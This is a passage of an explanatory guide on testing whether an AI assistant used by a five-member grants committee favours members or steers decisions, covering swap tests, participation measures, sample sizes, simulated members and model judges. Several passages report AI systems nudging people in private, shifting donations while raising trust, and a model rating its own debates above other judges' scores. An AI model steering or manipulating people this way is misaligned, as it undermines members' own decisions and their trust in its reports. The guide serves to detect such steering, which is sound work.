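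Taking sides on such a question could also make the assistant less useful later. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans, found that a model was less effective at correcting people's economic misconceptions when they had read that it was biased. If Ana decides that the assistant is on Dora's side, she may ignore its next correction, including one about the attendance register. Giving an opinion may not bring the sides together either. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, suggests that moderates were the easiest to convince and that people with extreme views could become more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them.

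When the committee does want an opinion, it should come after the members' own views but not immediately before the vote, when nobody has time to reply. A workable order is:

1. Members discuss the options and privately record a provisional choice.
2. The assistant gives its opinion only if the committee has asked for it. It uses one short message to everyone, with its main reason, its main doubt and a reminder that it may be wrong.
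3. Members have at least ten minutes to argue with it, and the assistant answers questions without repeating its recommendation.
4. Members vote in secret, and the minutes record how many changed their choice after the opinion.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested short warnings before conversations with a persuasive model, and it gives the reminder some support. Keeping the message short gives members fewer claims to weigh at once. The ten minutes are a guess. If three members switch to the assistant's choice, it may have made a good argument. But if the decision is hard to reverse, the committee could confirm the vote at its next meeting, without the assistant commenting on the merits.

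## Testing whether the AI favours some members

An assistant may favour one member even when the committee votes in secret and hears the assistant's opinion early. If a summary opens with Ana's position, nobody can tell from that meeting alone whether the assistant favours her or her position was the most important one. To find out, the committee needs to see what the assistant would have written if someone else had held the same position. It can test this before relying on the assistant for real decisions.

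### Swap tests

A swap test reruns the AI on the same transcript with one feature changed, such as a speaker's title. If the output changes by more than it normally varies, the feature probably caused the change.

1. Choose a transcript whose speakers agree to its use, or write one. It should contain at least two positions that could reasonably open a summary.
2. Decide what to count, such as whose position comes first, how many words each member gets or which option the assistant proposes.
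3. Run the original transcript 100 times, each time in a new conversation, with the mandate and settings that the committee will use.
4. Change one feature and run the new version 100 times.
5. Ask somebody who can't see which version produced each summary to do the counting.
6. Restore the original before changing the next feature.

| Feature | What to change | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Exchange "Ana" and "Dora" throughout, including where others mention them | A personal detail may no longer fit the speaker |
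| Titles | Remove "(chair)" after Ana's name | "Let's move on, Ben" still reveals who is in charge |
| Speaking order | Rearrange the members' opening statements | Replies stop making sense, so this suits only statements written in advance |
| Length | Shorten Ana's statement or lengthen Emil's, keeping the same reasons | The edit may also change how strong the case seems |

Removing only the label may not be enough to test the effect of titles, because the models that Hu and Qu tested reacted much more to the introduction of an expert panel than to the word "expert" alone. The committee should run a second version that removes both the label and any sentence in the instructions about Ana chairing the meeting.

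Name swaps can miss bias that comes from how people write. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that writing styles associated with women or men influenced models' behaviour more than names did. A fifth test could rewrite Dora's remarks in Ana's style, for example by changing "I wonder whether we could" to "We should". Dora should check that the new wording still expresses her view.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used a swap test on the care records of 617 older people in London. A model rewrote each record to swap the person's gender. Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched, and records that the swap would have made implausible, such as one mentioning a mastectomy. Meta's Llama 3 summarised the two versions alike. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Both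 models date from 2024, so the results are limited evidence about current products, but they show that finding no bias in one model doesn't mean another is unbiased.

Order effects vary by model too. In the parliamentary summaries that Cunningham and colleagues studied, two Claude models represented early speakers best, while Gemma 3 and Phi-4 favoured late ones. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no meaningful order effect when models summarised separately written opinions.

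### Reading a difference of 21 points

In an invented test, Ana's position leads the summary in 62 of 100 runs when the transcript labels her as chair and in 41 of 100 when it doesn't. The difference is 21 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if the committee repeated the whole test, is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 100) ≈ 0.069,

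or about 7 points. Two standard errors on either side give a range of roughly 7 to 35 points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about three tests out of 1,000, so the label almost certainly matters for this transcript, although its effect could be modest or very large.

The result may not hold for other transcripts. All 200 runs used the same meeting, and another 1,000 runs of it would only measure the same case more precisely. Ten transcripts with 100 runs of each version would be more informative. The committee should also choose its main comparison in advance. Testing four features for each of five members makes 20 comparisons, and on average one will look significant at the usual 5% level even if the assistant treats everyone alike.

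With 100 runs of each version, the test will reliably detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. Real effects can be smaller. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had models try to persuade each other and found that one small model succeeded in 25.0% of cases as the lower-status speaker and 30.9% as the higher-status one. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 900 runs of each version, which is feasible because the runs need no human participants.

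Even without her title, Ana's position comes first in 41 runs, compared with about 20 if all five positions were equally likely to lead. She may have given the best reasons, or the assistant may favour the first speaker, the longest statement or questions about money. If her question about the deficit still comes first under Dora's name, the assistant is favouring the question regardless of who asks it.

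Whether the difference is unfair depends on the mandate. The draft mandate lets Ana control the timetable but gives her position no priority, so a 21-point advantage violates it. The committee could remove titles from transcripts or have the assistant summarise each member separately, and then repeat the test.

### Measuring who talks

Once the assistant is in use, the committee can measure participation inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe unequal incomes. To calculate it, take the difference in word count between every pair of members, add up the differences, and divide by the number of members times the total number of words. The grants committee's counts of 300, 150, 90, 45 and 15 make ten pairs, whose differences add up to 1,350. The coefficient is

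1,350 / (5 × 600) = 0.45.

A value of 0 means everyone spoke equally. The highest possible value for five people is 0.8, when one person does all the talking. Choi and Nixon prefer an index that corrects for group size and runs from 0 to 1 (*Measuring Inclusion in Interaction*, 2026). The grants committee would score 0.56 on such a scale (0.45 divided by 0.8).

As a rough comparison, *CIG* (2026) reports an average Gini coefficient of 0.42 for extracts from community discussions in Durham and 0.21 for those from more tightly moderated television debates. Those figures exclude the moderators' turns. If Ana used 100 of her 300 words to run the meeting, excluding those 100 words lowers the committee's coefficient to 0.38.

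The assistant's words need to be counted separately from the members' words. Choi and Nixon compared 37 teams of three people with 37 teams of two people and an AI. On their index, inequality in the number of words was 0.39 without the AI and 0.64 with it, because the AI wrote so much. Inequality in the number of turns did not differ significantly.

The Gini coefficient doesn't show who dominates. It would still be 0.45 if Ana and Emil swapped word counts, so the committee should also look at each member's share. *A Sociophysics Approach to Measuring Democracy in the Decision Making* (2026) points out that the coefficient also measures only how unevenly people take part, not how much. If five members said one word each, it would be 0, the score for perfect equality.

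Equal airtime also doesn't guarantee equal influence. Each member could speak 120 words and the final list of options could still contain only Ana's. A member who speaks little can also influence the result. Emil spoke 2.5% of the words about the youth centre, but the revised statement promised the Friday club another room, as he had suggested.

### Measuring whose points survive

Uptake, or how much the group uses a member's contribution, is closer to influence. *DeliChess* (2026), a study of groups solving chess puzzles, checked whether another person responded relevantly within three turns of certain kinds of remark, such as by giving reasons when asked for them. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) looked for related discussion within 20 seconds of a device voicing a point on a member's behalf, and found it for 4 of 13 points. Short windows miss later effects, though. In one session, a participant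 returned to a point the device had voiced well after the group had moved on.

Automatic measures of uptake are not yet reliable. Choi and Nixon scored each remark by how closely other people's next four turns resembled it in meaning, minus its resemblance to randomly chosen turns elsewhere in the conversation. They tested the measure on generated conversations in which two speakers ignored a third speaker's ideas. It barely distinguished the ignored speaker from the others, because people often repeat an idea when they dismiss it. Counting endorsements also failed, because people say "yeah" to all kinds of remarks.

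A group of five can check this by hand. For each question or proposal, somebody records whether another member responded to its substance, whether the summary includes it, and whether it affected the options or the decision. If members respond to Dora's points in the meeting but the summary keeps omitting them, the assistant is the likely cause. If nobody responds to her points during the discussion, the problem probably lies with the group. Low uptake isn't always unfair, because some ideas are bad. A reply can also be relevant to an earlier remark without having been prompted by it.

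### Checking who said what

A summary can include Dora's point but credit it to Ben. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) lists several errors worth looking for, including missed turns, swapped speakers, changed meanings, and opinions presented as facts.

Common scoring software is poor at finding these errors. Cunningham and colleagues invented a debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste and Ringo prefers pastries. A standard measure of similarity gave a faithful summary 0.79, a summary that reversed John's and Paul's opinions 0.72, and an accurate paraphrase 0.62. The researchers then had a model reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone and compared it with what that person had said. This method gave the summary with the reversed opinions 0.50, below the paraphrase's 0.56.

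A committee can run a similar test without software. Somebody who missed the meeting reads the summary and writes down what each member seems to think, and the members check the result. This shows whether the summary is accurate and clear to an outsider.

Each member should also privately rate, from 1 to 7, how accurately the summary states their view. If the ratings are 7, 7, 6, 5 and 2 one month and 6, 6, 5, 5 and 5 the next, the average is 5.4 both times, but in the first month the summary badly misstated one member's view. The committee should therefore report the lowest score beside the average. *Moving Phones, Active Peers* (2026) similarly measured closeness in groups of four by basing the group's score on each person's weakest tie.

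The lowest score is an imperfect measure because one harsh rater can keep it down, and Emil may give a 6 to avoid trouble. A low rating is easier to check if members point out the sentence they think is wrong. Members may also approve an accurate account of their own view without noticing that the summary opens with somebody else's question.

### How many groups it takes to detect steering

Finding out whether an assistant steers decisions requires comparing decisions made with and without it, and choosing at random when to use it. If Ana switches it on only for difficult items, the comparison can't separate the assistant's effect from the effect of difficulty. A suitable outcome to compare when testing for favouritism is the share of disputed decisions that match the chair's private first choice.

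Small shifts require a lot of data. If each group works both with and without the AI, the number of groups needed is

G = (z₁ + z₂)² / d².

Here *d* is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts across groups. The value z₁ depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm, and z₂ on statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. With a 5% false-alarm risk and 80% power, the top of the fraction is about 7.85.

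A single committee can't decide the same item twice, so it would have to toss a coin to assign each decision to one of two conditions, then compare the two sets of decisions. This requires more data than deciding each item twice would, and *d* then measures the shift between the sets relative to the ordinary spread of the committee's decisions.

| Size of shift (*d*) | Groups that each work both ways | Decisions by a single committee |
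|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 197 | 786 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 126 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 50 |

At 20 important decisions a year, the grants committee would take about 39 years to detect a shift of 0.2. Parisi and colleagues designed their second charity experiment to detect a change in agreement of 0.19. The formula gives a required sample of 264 groups, after allowing for two comparisons. They recruited enough people for 265 groups, and 225 groups finished. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) compared speaking times in only seven groups. Talk was more balanced when an AI gave feedback, but the sample was too small to measure the effect precisely.

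Testing for small shifts is therefore a job for developers and researchers, who can pool results from many committees. But they can miss steering if they look only at the average, because an assistant can raise spending on roofs and lower it on youth clubs without changing the total.

A committee can run a more modest check. The assistant summarises members' positions in random order, and members privately record their preferences before and after reading the summary. If they keep moving towards whichever position came first, the order is influencing them. This check may also take many meetings to give a clear result, and it can't detect influence unrelated to order.

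### Why satisfaction can't replace the other measures

People can be satisfied with an assistant that steers them. In the charity experiments, participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the AI shifted their donations.

Ratings can also miss real benefits. Córdova and colleagues tested an assistant that helped groups choose the right job candidate, but members who had it rated the flow of the discussion, the pooling of information and their mutual respect about the same as members who didn't.

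A satisfaction survey is still useful for finding out whether members will keep using the assistant and whether its messages annoy them. It can't show whether the record is accurate or whether the assistant changed a decision.

### Simulated members

Real groups are expensive, so developers often test assistants on simulated ones. These simulations can show whether an assistant follows a stated rule, as in the simulated workplaces that Yang and colleagues built. They are much less reliable as evidence of how people will behave.

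One reason is that simulated members agree too easily. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* gave each agent a real participant's starting answer to a logic puzzle. Among the groups in which every person spoke, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the simulated groups, or 95.6% when the model used its reasoning mode. In a disguised version of the puzzle, 74% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, but the agents almost always did, so a simulation like this can't test whether an assistant helps someone like Emil speak.

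*Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (Vijjini, Mysore and colleagues, 2026) also found that open disagreement and tension were rare in three simulation systems, even when the researchers varied the team's size, expertise and task.

Simulated members can also change their minds for reasons unrelated to what others say. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models the profiles of Korean citizens and had them debate policy. Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, but in five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same when no agent could see what the others had written. A developer who saw such agents change sides after an assistant spoke might wrongly attribute the change to the assistant, so any simulated test needs a version in which the agents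 hear nothing.

Realistic starting positions help but aren't enough. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), simulated belief changes matched people's only when the models started from realistic positions, and even then some models failed. The agents in the logic puzzle had real starting answers and still agreed too often. Jang and colleagues built agents from records of people in a real deliberative poll, but these agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed.

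### Language models as judges

A model used to score the thousands of summaries that a swap test can produce may not agree closely with people. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the correlation between general-purpose models' judgements of summaries and people's never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match. A model trained for the task reached about 0.48. Its correlation rose to 0.70 when it ranked five summarising models, but a committee wants to judge one summary of its own meeting.

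Models seem more reliable when the question is narrow. When Cunningham and colleagues had a model extract what a summary attributed to a particular speaker, human checkers found 96% of the extractions accurate. Vijjini and colleagues' judge labelled remarks by type, such as agreeing or giving information, and got 84.1% of a small sample right. These figures aren't directly comparable with the correlations, but they suggest asking a judge narrow questions such as "Whose position comes first?" rather than broad ones such as "Is this summary fair?"

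Judges can be biased too. GPT-6-sol rated the reasoning in its own debates at 2.75 out of 3, while judges from two other companies gave the same reasoning an average of 1.95. Rickman tested three tools for scoring the tone of a text before using them, and dropped one because it scored otherwise identical records differently for men and women.

Random mistakes make a real difference look smaller. If a judge wrongly records who came first in 10% of summaries, whichever version it is reading, the 21-point effect shrinks to

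21 × (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 16.8 points.

Mistakes that depend on the label are worse, because they can make the AI appear to favour some members when it doesn't. The tester should therefore use a judge from a different developer, replace names and titles with neutral codes before scoring, and have two people score perhaps 50 summaries as a check. The judge that Liu and colleagues used agreed with human raters at 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

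### Safeguards during use

Tests find problems only when somebody runs them, so the committee also needs standing rules. The evidence for most of these rules is indirect.

The draft mandate lets every member read the assistant's standing instructions, and the committee should keep earlier versions too. Reading the instructions could reveal a bias that is hard to notice in conversation, as the voice agent's nudges were in the private rooms. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) describes Deliberation.io, a platform whose AI components communities can audit and govern. This suggests that openness is practical, but not that it makes an assistant fairer. Reading the instructions can't replace testing, because in Cunningham and colleagues' study, telling models to give every speaker equal attention did not remove the order bias from the summaries.

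The assistant should keep a log that records private messages without revealing their content. The complaints about private messages in Córdova and colleagues' experiment support disclosure, but no experiment has tested such a log. A careless version could expose Emil. If the log showed that he wrote to the assistant at 8.14, and an unsigned objection appeared at 8.16, everyone would know the objection was his. The log could instead give only a monthly total for conversations that members start. For those that the assistant starts, it could list the recipients, which would show whether the assistant coaches Ana more than the others.

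The right to correct the record has somewhat better support. Summaries can misattribute remarks, and in the Habermas Machine experiments, statements improved when the system took members' critiques into account. Corrections are easiest while people remember what they said. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a system that, during a meeting, writes a short summary for each speaker so that people can fix mistakes about who said what. The assistant must also use the corrected version from then on, or Dora will have to correct the same error every month.

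Finally, the committee has to agree who may change the settings, which include the model, the standing instructions and when the assistant speaks. Rickman's two models gave different results on the same records, so a swap test is no longer good evidence once somebody changes the model. The finance office could make urgent security changes and report them the same day, while any other change would need a committee vote. After either kind of change, somebody should run the swap test again before the assistant summarises another disputed item.
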